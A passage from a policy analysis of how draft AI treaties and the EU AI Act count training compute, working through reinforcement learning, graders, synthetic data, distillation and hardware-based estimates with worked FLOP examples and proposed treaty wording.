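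Applying the MIRI draft requires knowing when a model was created. A model trained with 3e24 FLOP is legal only if it predates the agreement, so a developer who secretly trained one afterward would claim that it was older. A model's parameters don't reliably show when it was trained. Public download records would usually show whether an openly released model predates the agreement, but a company's unreleased models may have left no trace outside the company.

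Scher and colleagues already give states 120 days to register their large chip clusters, and drafters could require a similar register of models. For each model above 1e24 FLOP, a company would submit a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the parameters that changes if anyone alters them. Companies could register secret models this way because the code would not reveal the parameters. Any model above the cap that was missing from the register would count as new unless its owner proved otherwise.

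## Counting reinforcement learning

A developer who knows how much further training an older model may receive still has to count that training. Reinforcement learning is the hardest kind to count because the model generates most of its own training data during the run, and the chips can perform more operations running models than adjusting parameters.

Suppose the example model predates the MIRI draft, so any further run on it may use at most 1e23 FLOP. Its developer plans a reinforcement learning run with a trillion tokens of rollouts.

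### One cycle, step by step

Each cycle begins with a batch of tasks, such as programming exercises. The model writes several answers to each task. This needs only forward passes, so the chips do the same work as when the model answers a customer. Over the whole run, writing a trillion tokens takes 2 × 8e9 × 1e12 = 1.6e22 FLOP.

A grader then scores the rollouts. The grader may be a program that checks the answer or a second model, such as a reward model. If a grader with 70 billion parameters processes every token once, it uses 2 × 70e9 × 1e12, or 1.4e23 FLOP, again all in forward passes.

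Finally, the chips process the rollouts again, this time with forward and backward passes, and adjust the parameters. This takes 6 × 8e9 × 1e12, or 4.8e22 FLOP. The updated model then writes the next batch of answers.

Generating the rollouts and training on them takes 6.4e22 FLOP, or eight operations per parameter per token. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the same figure of eight for rollout tokens in its compute formula, which has no term for a grader. The run is legal if the grader's compute is left out, but including it brings the total to 2.04e23 FLOP, about twice the cap.

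| Step | FLOP | Kind of computation | MIRI draft | JRC study's two questions | Commission's general rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rollouts | 1.6e22 | Ordinary use of the model | Probably counts | Counts | Counts |
| Grading them | 1.4e23 | Ordinary use of another model | Unclear | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| Updating the parameters | 4.8e22 | Training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
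| Training the grader beforehand | Varies | Training of another model | Separate run | Does not count | Does not count |

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues covers "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". The whole reinforcement learning cycle is probably one such process, so the rollouts count as well as the updates. The draft lists reinforcement learning as a whole among its examples, and without rollouts the model would have nothing to learn from. A developer could still argue that only the update optimises anything.

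The definition does not mention graders, so it is less clear whether the grader counts. An inspector would say that the scores determine every update, so the grader belongs to the process. The developer would reply that the grader is a separate, finished model and that running finished models is legal.

The JRC study's second question, whether a computation creates inputs that depend on the model's current state, clearly covers the rollouts. On graders, Erben and colleagues seem to take two positions. They recommend counting the compute a frozen grader uses to score answers, but in the Tülu case they treat the ratings as reusable data and leave them out. The two positions can be reconciled, since other developers can reuse ratings of a fixed collection of answers but have little use for scores of rollouts that the example model generated halfway through its training. On that reading, the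 1.4e23 FLOP counts.

The European Commission counts the forward passes that generate non-public training data, including data the developer discards, so all rollouts count towards the systemic-risk threshold. It exempts the compute used to train reward models but does not mention the compute used to run them. Running a reward model during training contributes to the trained model's capabilities, so that compute counts under the general rule. The exemption for evaluations covers only purely diagnostic work, such as scoring the same answers with the same reward model just to measure progress.

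### Whether a treaty should count the grader

The best argument against counting the grader's compute is that people could do the same job. If human reviewers gave the same scores, the example model would learn the same things and the total would be 6.4e22 FLOP. Counting the grader makes the total depend on whether a person or a model gave the scores, which does not affect how dangerous the finished model is.

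A treaty should count the compute used to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, because leaving it out would let developers use unlimited uncounted compute. A developer could have a very large model reason at length about every answer before scoring it, and the more accurate scores would make the trained model more capable.

Counting the grader also leaves honest developers with reasonable choices. The developer could stay within the cap by using any grader with up to 18 billion parameters. It could also keep the 70-billion-parameter grader but show it only the final answers. If these make up a tenth of the tokens, grading takes 1.4e22 FLOP and the run totals 7.8e22 FLOP. If the same grader read everything and wrote a critique of equal length, grading would take 2.8e23 FLOP.

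A developer who rents a grader from another company may not know how many parameters it has, and so cannot count its operations. For runs large enough to need an advance report, drafters could require developers to use graders of known size, or require the grader's owner to report its parameter count directly to the enforcement agency.

Some developers also train a helper model during the run, commonly a value function, which predicts from an unfinished answer how well the finished one will score. If the example model's developer trained a value function of the same size on every rollout token, this would take another 4.8e22 FLOP and bring the run to 1.12e23 FLOP, even without a grader.

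The Commission explicitly exempts the training of value functions. Erben and colleagues would probably count it, because they count the training of both models when each shapes the other's training. They give the example of a model that produces images and another that learns to tell them from real ones. A value function also meets this condition, since it learns from the model's latest rollouts and its predictions guide the model's next update. The MIRI definition also seems to cover value functions, since the process optimises the parameters of both the model and its value function.

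The Commission's exemption applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model", so it covers a model that grades its own answers. The sensible reading is that the company counts that model's pre-training once, as the model's own, and not again for the grader. A literal reading would exempt the pre-training entirely because it also trained the grader, but the Commission says elsewhere that all compute directly contributing to parameter updates counts.

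### Reporting the run in advance

Under the MIRI draft, the developer must report this run before it starts, because it exceeds 1e22 FLOP however the grader's compute is counted. The draft requires the report to include all the training data, but most reinforcement learning data does not exist until the run is under way. The developer can supply the tasks, the grader and the code beforehand, and the drafters should state that these are enough.

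The estimate of total FLOP is also less reliable than for pre-training, where the developer fixes the number of tokens beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the number of tokens depends on the length of the model's answers, which can change during training. If the developer planned for 1,000 tokens per answer and the average rose to 2,000, the run would take 1.28e23 FLOP, not counting the grader, and the developer would have to stop it early. An advance report should therefore give a maximum number of rollout tokens, at which the run ends.

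Tokens from outside the model cause a similar error. When a model learns to use tools, its rollouts include web pages, error messages and other text that it reads but did not write. The chips process this text in both passes, so a developer who counted only the tokens the model wrote could underestimate the total by half or more.

Inspectors who look only for training would also miss part of the run. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting some chips with slow network cables, because training currently needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does. The restricted chips could still generate and grade rollouts. In the example, those two steps make up 1.56e23 of the 2.04e23 FLOP, so about three quarters of the run could take place in a facility that inspectors had cleared for ordinary use only. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft leaves unmonitored, could do the same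 work in about 114 days on the drafters' assumptions.

### Search in AlphaGo Zero

The split of compute between running a model and training it can be far more uneven. For each move in AlphaGo Zero's practice games, a neural network suggested moves, and a search program followed them several turns ahead, running the network again on the positions it reached. The search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion, and the network then learned to suggest that move directly.

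Erben and colleagues estimate that, because of this search, choosing a move took about 540 times as much compute as learning from it. At the same ratio, the developer of a new system could use only about 1.8e21 FLOP for learning before the total, including search, reached the MIRI cap of 1e24. If only learning counted, the same run would be too small to report. Drafters could settle the dispute over self-play by adding "including any search" to the MIRI definition.

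Language-model developers can do something similar by having a model write many answers and training it only on the best. Suppose the example model's developer keeps one answer in 64 and ends up with a trillion tokens of training data. Writing all the answers takes 1.02e24 FLOP, more than the cap for an entire new model, while learning from the chosen ones still takes 4.8e22. Erben and colleagues would count this kind of search when it is part of training, but not when a user runs it on a finished model.

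### Preference training in Tülu 405B

The preference training of Tülu 405B is at the other extreme. The developers collected all the answers beforehand and did not generate new ones as the model improved. Many researchers would not call this reinforcement learning, though it serves a similar purpose.

Erben and colleagues estimate about 5e20 FLOP by counting eight operations per parameter for each of about 150 million tokens, or 8 × 150e6 × 405e9. Six of the eight operations are for training, as in the example model's run, and the other two are for a forward pass through the starting version of the model. The estimate omits the compute used to write and grade the answers.

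Including those steps would hardly matter. Even if a trillion-parameter grader had read ten times as many tokens as the developers trained on, grading would have taken 3e21 FLOP, still below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold.

Tülu's preference training would use about half a per cent of the MIRI cap on post-training, so drafters don't need detailed rules for this kind of training. They can concentrate on methods in which the model keeps producing new rollouts.

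### Programs and simulators

For programming exercises, the developer can grade answers by running them against a set of tests instead of using a neural network. In the example, a trillion tokens could make up a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. If testing each answer took ten seconds on a processor performing 10 billion operations a second, the total would be 1e20 operations, less than 1% of what it took to write the answers, so a treaty could ignore the testing.

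Simulators can use much more compute. A model that learns to control a robot or drive a car may practise in a simulated world that runs on the same kind of chips as the model. Suppose each of a billion rollouts needs ten seconds of simulation at 10 trillion operations a second. The simulator would then perform 1e23 operations, which equals the post-training cap. Simulation programs often use FP32, which would double the count to 2e23 if the MIRI draft converts formats by bit length.

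The simulator arguably counts under the MIRI definition of FLOP, which refers to "mathematical operations done" and is not limited to neural networks. The simulator also meets the test in the JRC study's second question, because the simulated world responds to what the model does. The Commission's general rule covers the simulator too, since practice in it improves the model and none of the listed exclusions applies.

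A developer could easily leave the simulator out. The 6ND rule counts only operations inside the model, so a developer who used it for the whole run would miss the simulator. An estimate from chip use would include it, as long as the developer listed the chips that ran the simulator. Erben and colleagues point out that this method captures search and other unusual training procedures automatically but can't separate them out afterwards.

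A workable treaty rule would count simulators and test programs that run on AI chips and ignore those that run on ordinary processors. The MIRI draft already defines AI chips, and inspectors will be monitoring them anyway. The rule would sometimes count a simulator that adds little capability, but many affected projects, such as self-driving cars, could apply for the draft's exceptions.

When another language model takes part in the training, for example by playing an angry customer for the model being trained to calm down, its operations should count in the same way as a grader's.

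### Conversations that become training data

Companies can also train a model on its past conversations with users, which it generated when the chips were only serving customers. Suppose the example model writes 1e14 tokens in a year, which takes 1.6e24 FLOP. Its developer later chooses a thousandth of this text, 1e11 tokens, and trains the model on it. The training takes 4.8e21 FLOP and writing the chosen text took 1.6e21, for a total of 6.4e21, which is too small to report. If all the compute used to serve users that year counted, the total would be sixteen times the post-training cap.

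The Commission's rule on discarded data could be read to require the higher figure. In its example, a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. User conversations are usually private, and the developer discarded most of them. However, the developer would have generated the discarded conversations anyway to serve its customers. The AI Act's recital also refers to activities "intended to enhance" a model "prior to deployment", which does not describe serving customers.

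The answer to the JRC study's second question is less certain. The conversations depended on the model's state if users talked to the version that the developer is now training further, but they are closer to ordinary reusable data if they came from an older version. Under the MIRI draft, serving customers does not optimise any parameters, and it would be odd for a legal activity to become part of an illegal run months later because someone saved the text.

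Drafters could count two operations per parameter for every model-written token that enters training, regardless of why the model wrote it. Rejected text would count only if the developer had supplied the tasks. If rejected text never counted, a developer could send its own tasks through the public service, keep the best answers for training and classify the rest as customer use.

Choosing the conversations can take more compute than generating them. If the 70-billion-parameter grader read all 1e14 tokens, it would perform 1.4e25 operations, fourteen times the cap for a new model. The developer would do this only to improve the model, so it should count as training compute. Most developers would avoid using this much compute by grading a small sample or relying on users' own ratings, which take almost none.

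### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

These disputes would matter little if reinforcement learning remained a tiny share of training. The 20% estimate for DeepSeek-R1's post-training dates from early 2025 and covers one model. Erben and colleagues warn that it may not be representative, and note that DeepSeek was then the only developer of reasoning models that had published details of its methods.

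*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (May 2026), which examines the energy used to develop a family of language models, reports a similar measured figure, with reinforcement learning taking about 1.4 million GPU hours, or 17% of the total. The total excludes compute for data that the developers generated separately before training. For the versions designed to reason at length, reinforcement learning was the most resource-intensive stage of post-training, and most of its chip time and energy went to generating rollouts.

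This 17% is a share of chip time, which may differ considerably from the share of operations. In the example model's run, writing the rollouts takes a third as many operations as learning from them. But a model writes rollouts one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory, so writing can take longer than learning. Rollouts would therefore probably count for less under a cap in FLOP than under one in chip hours.

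Reinforcement learning's share of compute may well rise. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* predicts this because reasoning models write longer answers and models that use tools go through long sequences of actions. Controlled experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) give some support. They tested how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning in small models. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total increased.

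The example model is 400 times larger than that one, so the percentages may not carry over. For the larger models in the same experiments, additional reinforcement learning barely improved one measure of problem-solving and sometimes made the results slightly worse. But if a 32% share did suit a new model at the MIRI cap of 1e24 FLOP, its developer would want 3.2e23 FLOP of reinforcement learning. That amount is legal if it counts as part of pre-training, but it is more than three times the post-training cap if it counts as a post-training run.

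The published shares also depend on the counting rule. If the example model's developer counts only the updates, reinforcement learning makes up 9% of total compute, including pre-training. Adding the rollouts raises the share to 12%, and adding the grader raises it to 30%. Under the JRC study's 20% rule, the developer could leave the whole stage out of its detailed count in the first two cases but not in the third.

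## Counting synthetic data and distillation

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from text that it writes during training. A developer can also have another model, usually a larger one, write the training text in advance. Most of the computation then goes into generating that text, often on different chips and sometimes at a different company. The training may be legal or illegal depending on whether a treaty counts this computation toward its limit.

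Suppose the example model predates the MIRI draft. Its developer has a model with 400 billion active parameters write a trillion tokens of worked answers to science and programming questions. A simple program keeps the best tenth, and the developer fine-tunes the example model on it. Three separate amounts of compute go into the result:

- Training the example model on the kept text takes 6 × 8e9 × 1e11, or 4.8e21 FLOP.
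- Generating the text takes 2 × 400e9 × 1e12, or 8e23 FLOP. A tenth of this produced the text that the developer kept.
- Training the 400-billion-parameter model took about 3.8e25 FLOP, if it resembles Llama 3.1 405B.

Erben and colleagues point out that human-written text involves only the first of these amounts of compute. The table shows the running total as an inspector adds each amount.

| What the inspector counts | Total FLOP | Result under the MIRI caps | Closest rule |
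|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the kept text | 4.8e21 | Legal, with no report | JRC study |
| Also generating the kept text | 8.5e22 | Legal, but the developer must report it | None of the texts |
| Also generating the discarded text | 8.05e23 | Eight times the post-training cap | Commission guidelines, for private data |
| Also training the generating model | 3.9e25 | Far above both caps | Aguirre's tracing method |

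The last total exceeds the cap in every draft treaty that sets one, and falls below only the 1e27 limit in Aguirre's essay. The choice matters much less under the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 1e25 FLOP. The example model's pre-training, the generated text and the fine-tuning come to about 1.3e24 FLOP, about an eighth of that threshold.

### What the MIRI draft covers

The draft's articles on definitions and training, and the drafters' notes on them, contain no rule for counting generated data. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, and a model's parameters don't change while it generates data. On the simplest reading, therefore, only the 4.8e21 FLOP of fine-tuning counts, and the developer could do it without oversight or approval.

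An inspector could argue that generation and fine-tuning are one process because the developer generated the text only to train on it. The argument is more convincing if one program alternates between generating text and training on it than if the developer finished generating the text in March and began training in June. A developer who wanted a low count would therefore wait between the two steps.

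The draft's other controls don't close this gap. Under the drafters' assumptions about chip speed, sixteen H100s would need about 584 days to generate the trillion tokens, so the developer would probably use a larger, inspected facility. The inspectors would see an old model running, which the draft allows. The enforcement agency could refuse to approve training on generated text, but its list of approved techniques applies only to runs above 1e22 FLOP.

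### Whether generating the text should count

The European Commission counts the generation of private training data under its general rule, because a model can't learn from text that hasn't been generated. Recital 111 of the AI Act also supports this, listing synthetic data generation as one of three examples of what cumulative training compute includes.

Training on synthetic data can make a model much more capable with little training compute. Erben and colleagues report that models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on a standard test of mathematical reasoning, but a model with 125 million parameters scored 63% after fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data. This is one narrow test, and they add that small models still seem less flexible than larger ones across subjects. Even so, if a treaty doesn't count the compute used to generate data, a developer near the cap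 has a strong reason to shift compute from training to producing better data.

Erben and colleagues would nonetheless leave generation out of the compute count. Their main reason, as in the Tülu case, is that developers can train quite different models on the same text, so the compute belongs to the dataset and not to one model. They also doubt that anyone could find the machine-written parts of a large dataset and work out which model wrote them. But they concede that recital 111 supports including generation, which should therefore count under the AI Act.

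The argument from reuse also applies to downloaded base models, which thousands of developers can reuse, yet Erben and colleagues count the compute behind parameters that a developer builds into a new model. They would reply that the base model's parameters end up in the new model and the text does not, but this difference has little to do with what the new model can do. If ten developers train on the same private text, each model benefits from all of it, so the full 8e23 FLOP should count toward each one.

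People could not realistically have written this much text. A hundred billion tokens is about 75 billion words, which at a thousand words an hour would take 37,500 people a year of full-time work, not counting the time to check the answers. This weakens the better argument for leaving generation out, which is that people could have done the same work, as with graders. The developer used 8e23 FLOP because there was no practical alternative, so the compute is a reasonable measure of what went into the model.

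The Commission's rule is better for a treaty with a hard cap. Tracing the compute is a serious problem when a developer gets synthetic text from someone else, but a developer who generated the text on its own chips can add up the operations.

### Discarded text and failed experiments

Under the Commission's rule on discarded data, the developer must count all the text it generated, not just the tenth it kept. In the example, this raises the compute counted for generated text from 8e22 to 8e23 FLOP, which makes an otherwise legal run illegal.

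Erben and colleagues object that discarding generated text makes it impossible to say how much compute the remaining synthetic data represents. A developer might keep one answer in 10 or one in 100. If the example model's developer had kept only one token in 100, it would have used 8e24 FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens and keep the same 100 billion.

A figure for compute per sample matters to someone who has only the finished text, but whoever ran the generator needs only the total. That total should rise with stricter selection, because developers discard more text to get better text.

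Some discarded answers are just waste. If a software fault garbled nine of every ten answers from a developer's generator, the developer would have to count as much compute as one who chose carefully among ten good answers. But pre-training has the same problem, since a developer who uses an inefficient algorithm still has to count every operation. Inspectors could not fairly judge which operations were useful.

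The Commission's rule is easy to avoid because it exempts failed experiments in data generation. The example model's developer could generate the trillion tokens in ten batches, with slightly different instructions for each, keep the best batch and call the other nine failed experiments. The count would drop from 8e23 FLOP to 8e22, although the developer would have used the same amount of compute.

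A treaty could prevent this by exempting failed experiments only up to a small fixed amount, such as 1e21 FLOP for each model. That would allow 1.25 billion tokens from the 400-billion-parameter model, which should be enough to test whether a set of instructions works.

### The exemption for public data

The Commission could hardly avoid some exemption for public synthetic data. Web pages now contain a great deal of machine-written text, and a developer who collects them cannot know which model wrote which page.

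The exemption depends on whether the text is public, not on who made it. On a literal reading, the example model's developer could post its 100 billion tokens online and reduce its count from 8.05e23 to 4.8e21 FLOP. It would not have to post the discarded text, because the rule on discarded data applies only when the data used for training is not public. It is also unclear when the text has to be public. The developer might publish it a year after training, or publish it for a week and then take it down.

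In the EU, commercial secrecy discourages companies from publishing their best training data, since competitors could use it. Under a ban, publishing could be the only way to make a run legal, which would make it worth giving up that secrecy. Publishing would also work against the treaty's purpose, because other developers could then train on the same text without counting the compute that produced it.

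Drafters could keep the exemption for developers who find data but remove it for those who generate it: "A developer counts the compute that it used, or paid others to use, to generate training data, whether or not the data is public." Two companies could still avoid counting this compute by each publishing data for the other. An inspector would have to show that they had an arrangement, which would be difficult without a written record.

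The exemption may also be open to legal challenge in the EU, because recital 111 makes no exception for public data. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

In the example, the developer distils the larger model by training the student on text the teacher generated. A developer can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens.

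A language model predicts the next token by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "she poured the tea into the", a teacher model might give 60% to "cup", 20% to "pot" and 5% to "mug". Ordinary training text shows the student model only one of these words. Training on the teacher's probabilities also shows it that "pot" was plausible, "mug" was possible and "bicycle" was not, so it learns more from each token.

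The teacher has to process every token that the student trains on, which takes two operations per teacher parameter per token. If the 400-billion-parameter model processes the 100 billion tokens and provides its probabilities to the student, it performs 8e22 FLOP. The student's own training adds 4.8e21 FLOP, so the total is 8.5e22 FLOP, just below the MIRI cap on post-training and well above the reporting threshold.

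Erben and colleagues count the compute a teacher uses to produce probabilities for the student, but not the compute a model uses to write reusable text. They reason, as in the Tülu case, that other developers can't easily reuse the probabilities. If the teacher is frozen, meaning it does not change during the student's training, they count the compute used to run it but not the compute used to train it, as they do with graders.

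The distinction between probabilities and text is doubtful when the teacher is frozen. The teacher's probabilities for a given text don't depend on the student, so any student that divides text into the same tokens could learn from them. Storing them all is difficult, because with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes for each probability, the full set for 100 billion tokens would fill about 26 petabytes. But a developer could store probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which would need a few thousand times less space, and then share the file as easily as a large text collection.

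The distinction also gives different results for identical computations. A teacher model calculates probabilities to choose each word it writes. Those forward passes count if the developer saves the probabilities and trains the student on them, but not if the developer saves only the words, which are treated as reusable data. Under a cap, developers would save the words and discard the probabilities.

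A treaty that counted the compute used to generate private text would remove this problem, because the teacher's forward passes would count in both cases. The Commission already comes close to this, because its general rule counts compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That rule covers running a teacher to obtain its probabilities, although the Commission does not mention this case.

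### Whether a student carries its teacher's training

The teacher's abilities come from its own training, which took far more compute than the student's developer used. The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines as counting that compute towards the distilled model. On that reading, a student of a teacher trained with 3.8e25 FLOP would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The Commission's annex exempts the training of parent models used in distillation, which contradicts DLA Piper's reading. DLA Piper applies that reading to the lower threshold of 1e23 FLOP, where the annex is even clearer. At that threshold, only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's own parameters counts. The reading may reflect the earlier draft, which did count the training of parent models.

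DLA Piper may still be right about the outcome when a company distils its own model. The Commission treats later development by the same company as part of one model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation when explaining why it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A small student could therefore share its teacher's legal duties without having the teacher's compute added to its own. If another company made an identical student, the student would probably be judged by its own training compute. DLA Piper's other example, quantised versions, is stronger because a quantised version stores an existing model's parameters with fewer digits and is still largely the same model.

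Erben and colleagues give two reasons not to count a teacher model's training compute toward a student's total, even if every developer published its figures. First, nobody can measure how much of a teacher's training compute is reflected in the quality of its output. Second, even if someone could show that a teacher had improved a student by a certain amount, there would be no sound way to convert that improvement into FLOP. A full count would add the same 3.8e25 FLOP to a student trained on one paragraph of the teacher's writing as to one trained on a trillion tokens.

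The argument for counting the teacher's training compute is that distillation can pass on abilities with little compute. A developer limited to 1e24 FLOP could train a student on the output of a model that took 38 times as much, and the student might be much better than 1e24 FLOP would otherwise allow. However, the teacher already exists, and the MIRI draft lets people keep using it. A student that only imitates an openly available teacher adds little danger. It adds more if the teacher had been kept private, since the student spreads abilities that few people had. A student may also surpass its teacher if the developer selects strictly enough among the teacher's answers, but counting the compute used to generate the discarded answers already limits that.

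Leaving out the teacher's training is therefore sensible if the teacher was legal. Without that condition, a developer could secretly train a model with 3.8e25 FLOP, use it to generate training data, delete it and declare only the student. A clause to prevent this could read: "The compute that trained a teacher does not count towards its student if the teacher's own training complied with this agreement or took place before it." A developer would have to name the teacher to claim the exemption.

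### Evidence of generation

When a developer reports a run above 1e22 FLOP under the MIRI draft, the enforcement agency can see all the training data and ask for further documents about the run. The data alone would not reveal much, because it would omit the discarded nine tenths, and the kept tenth might look like text from any of several models. The useful documents are the records of the generating jobs, which show the model, the instructions, the number of tokens and the filter's score for each answer.

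Chip records can show that a large job took place. At 20% of their rated speed, a thousand H100s would need about 47 days to generate the trillion tokens, which is hard to hide from the building's owner. Erben and colleagues note that companies renting out chips in the cloud already hold billing and performance data on their customers' work. They suggest that tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them are a sign of large-scale training. Generating text doesn't require connecting that many chips, because separate groups can write different answers. The records of a company generating synthetic data therefore look much like those of a company answering its customers' questions.

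If a developer deletes its records of generating synthetic data, the inspector can't tell what some of the chip time was used for. Drafters could require developers to keep these records for as long as they keep the model. If the records were missing, the inspector could count all unexplained work on the same chips in the months before training toward the model's training compute.

Developers could also generate an enormous amount of text just before the agreement took effect and train on it for years afterwards. Counting the compute used to generate this text would require reconstructing old jobs, often without records, while exempting it would favor the developers who had stockpiled the most. The least bad option is probably to exempt text that a developer registers by a fixed date, using the same kind of digital fingerprint as for older models, and to count everything else.

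### Text from an outside service

All of this evidence is much weaker when the developer buys the text. Many companies sell access to their models over the internet without revealing the parameters. The customer sends instructions, receives text and pays by the token. If the example model's developer bought its trillion tokens this way, its bills would show roughly how many tokens it received, including those it later discarded, but not how many operations each token took.

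To apply the 6ND rule's figure of two operations per parameter, the developer would have to guess the size of the seller's model. If the model has 20 billion active parameters, the whole project takes 4.5e22 FLOP and is legal. If it has 400 billion, the project takes 8.05e23 FLOP, about eight times the cap. The total would be higher still if the seller generated several answers to each question and returned only the best. Chip records don't help the developer, because a company can measure computation only on hardware that it controls, as Erben and colleagues point out.

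The compute behind synthetic data is even harder to count when a developer buys the data from several services. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a training dataset whose creators used 17 models, many of them closed, with undisclosed compute.

Under the Commission's rule, the same 100 billion tokens can therefore have very different counts depending on how the developer got them.

| How the developer gets the text | FLOP in an honest count |
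|---|---|
| Generates it and keeps it private | 8.05e23 |
| Generates it and publishes it | 4.8e21 |
| Downloads it from a public source | 4.8e21 |
| Buys it from a seller that discloses the compute | 8.05e23 |
| Buys it from a seller that discloses nothing | Unknown, but at least 4.8e21 |

This is unfair to a company that does its own work and keeps good records. It would also encourage developers to set up a separate firm to generate their data and sell it to them without documentation. The line between private and public text is also uncertain, since a dataset that anyone can buy is arguably accessible to the public.

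Leaving out all generation, as the JRC study suggests, would treat everyone equally but give everyone the same loophole. Drafters could instead require any company that sells generated text in large quantities, say more than 10 billion tokens to one customer in a year, to report the operations per token to the enforcement agency in confidence. The agency would then tell the buyer how much to add to its count, which would reveal something about the seller's model but not its design.

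For text without such a report, the agency could set a default FLOP count per token. At the example's 8e12 FLOP per kept token, a developer could fine-tune the example model on about 12 billion purchased tokens before reaching the post-training cap. A buyer could avoid the default by showing that the text, such as a newspaper's archive, was written before capable language models existed. A buyer of recent human writing would have a harder time proving that people wrote it, and might have to pay for records of who did.

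## Measuring a run and checking the declared figure

A developer has to turn its records into a declared total, and other governments have to decide whether to believe it. Developers estimate training compute either from the chips and how long they ran (the hardware method) or from the model and how much text it processed (the architecture method).

### The two methods and their records

For the hardware method, the developer multiplies the number of chips, the rated speed of each, their running time, and utilisation, which is the share of the rated speed the chips achieved. Suppose the developer of the example model pre-trained it on 1,000 H100s for 337 hours at 40% utilisation. The total is 1,000 × 989e12 × (337 × 3,600) × 0.4, or 4.8e23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during the run, the European Commission has developers apply the formula to each period separately and add the results.

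In the architecture method, the developer applies the 6ND rule, or a more detailed formula, to each stage of training. This gives the same total for the example model.

| | Hardware method | Architecture method |
|---|---|---|
| Records needed | Number and type of chips, hours, number format, utilisation logs | Active parameters, tokens in each stage, text lengths, training code |
| What it misses | Work on chips that the developer left off the list or doesn't control | Steps that the developer left out of the formula |
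| Main source of error | Utilisation | Attention on long texts |
| Can it separate activities? | Not when they share a chip | Yes |
| Trade secrets revealed | Few | The model's design and the amount of training data |

The hardware method counts everything the chips did, which is a problem when the counting rule excludes some of that work. If a company trains the example model and answers customers' questions on the same chips, the logs show one total for both. Erben and colleagues report that current chips can't measure utilisation separately for two programs running at once, and they recommend using the rated speed of the shortest number format when the programs use different ones. If the customer service ran in FP8 and the training in FP16, this could double the training figure, from 4.8e23 to 9.6e23 FLOP. Such overcounting is tolerable under the AI Act, but under a treaty ban it would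 make a clearly legal run appear close to the limit.

The logs are also bulky, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips one fails about every half hour. Erben and colleagues would therefore let companies submit averages for the number of chips, the utilisation and the total time. That would leave a verifier with only a few numbers to examine, which a dishonest developer could more easily invent.

An architecture estimate is only as complete as the developer's list of steps. To make omissions easier to find, Erben and colleagues want developers to supply a formula for each training phase and diagrams of how data moves through it. Software called a profiler can count the operations in a piece of training code, which avoids disputes about the arithmetic, but it can't count operations in code the developer withholds.

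Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, mainly because it is simple, works for any training technique and protects trade secrets. They add that only the architecture method works if the rules treat some training techniques differently from others. The secrecy argument is weaker under the MIRI draft, because the enforcement agency already has access to the code and data of every run above 1e22 FLOP.

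### Rated speed and achieved speed

Chips never run at their rated speed for long during training, because they wait for data from memory and some calculations have to finish before others can begin. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%.

The table shows how many days sixteen H100s would need to reach each of the MIRI draft's thresholds with FP16 numbers.

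| Utilisation | 1e22 FLOP | 1e23 FLOP | 1e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (rated speed) | 7.3 | 73 | 730 |
| 60% | 12 | 122 | 1,217 |
| 40% | 18 | 183 | 1,825 |
| 20% | 37 | 365 | 3,650 |

The MIRI draft's figure of 730 days is based on chips running in FP8 at 50% utilisation, which is as fast as FP16 at full utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the chips would need about 913 days.

Scher and colleagues count achieved operations for a training run and rated speed for a cluster of chips. Sixteen H100s that train for 730 days at 40% utilisation in FP16 therefore count as using 4e23 FLOP, which is legal for a new model. This division is sensible because an inspector can read a chip's rated speed from the manufacturer's data sheet, but can't measure what chips achieve without monitoring them. The cap in the 2023 compute-cap draft presumably also refers to operations performed.

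Rated speed still helps an inspector of training runs, because it limits how many operations a chip can perform in a given time. One H100 at its full FP16 speed would take about 281,000 hours to perform 1e24 operations. If a developer can prove that an FP16 run took fewer chip-hours than that, the run was below the cap, whatever its utilisation. For FP8 the threshold is about 140,000 hours. This proof works only for runs well under the cap, up to about 4e23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The example model used less than half of the allowance, but its developer could not use this argument because the run took 337,000 chip-hours.

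### Where the utilisation figure comes from

Everything else in the hardware formula is easy to establish, so the accuracy of the result depends mostly on utilisation. Developers usually calculate utilisation from the number of tokens the model processes each second. In the example, 1,000 chips at 40% utilisation process about 8.2 million tokens a second. The developer multiplies that rate by the operations per token, which come from the 6ND rule, and divides by the chips' combined rated speed.

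This makes the calculation circular, because the chip count and the rated speed cancel out and the hardware formula reduces to 6ND. A developer who submits both estimates has submitted the same estimate twice, so inspectors learn nothing when the two agree. Drafters who require both methods should therefore require a utilisation figure from another source, such as operation counters on the chips or a test that inspectors observe.

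Many published estimates use an assumed utilisation instead. The Commission estimates one model's training compute at 6.5e23 FLOP, based on 370,000 H100-hours at an assumed 50% utilisation. The same hours give 2.6e23 at 20% and 7.9e23 at 60%. The model has about a billion parameters, so under the 6ND rule 6.5e23 FLOP would mean training on more than 100 trillion tokens. The most tokens in any of the Commission's other examples is 36 trillion, which would give about 2.2e23 FLOP for this model. Either the chips achieved far less than 50%, or they also did other work, such as running a teacher model. The Commission doesn't comment on the difference, but an inspector would want the developer to explain it.

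The word "utilisation" can also mislead. Common monitoring tools report the share of time a chip was doing any work, but a chip that is busy 95% of the time may still achieve only 40% of its rated speed. A developer who put 95% into the formula would declare 1.14e24 FLOP for the example model and appear to have broken the ban.

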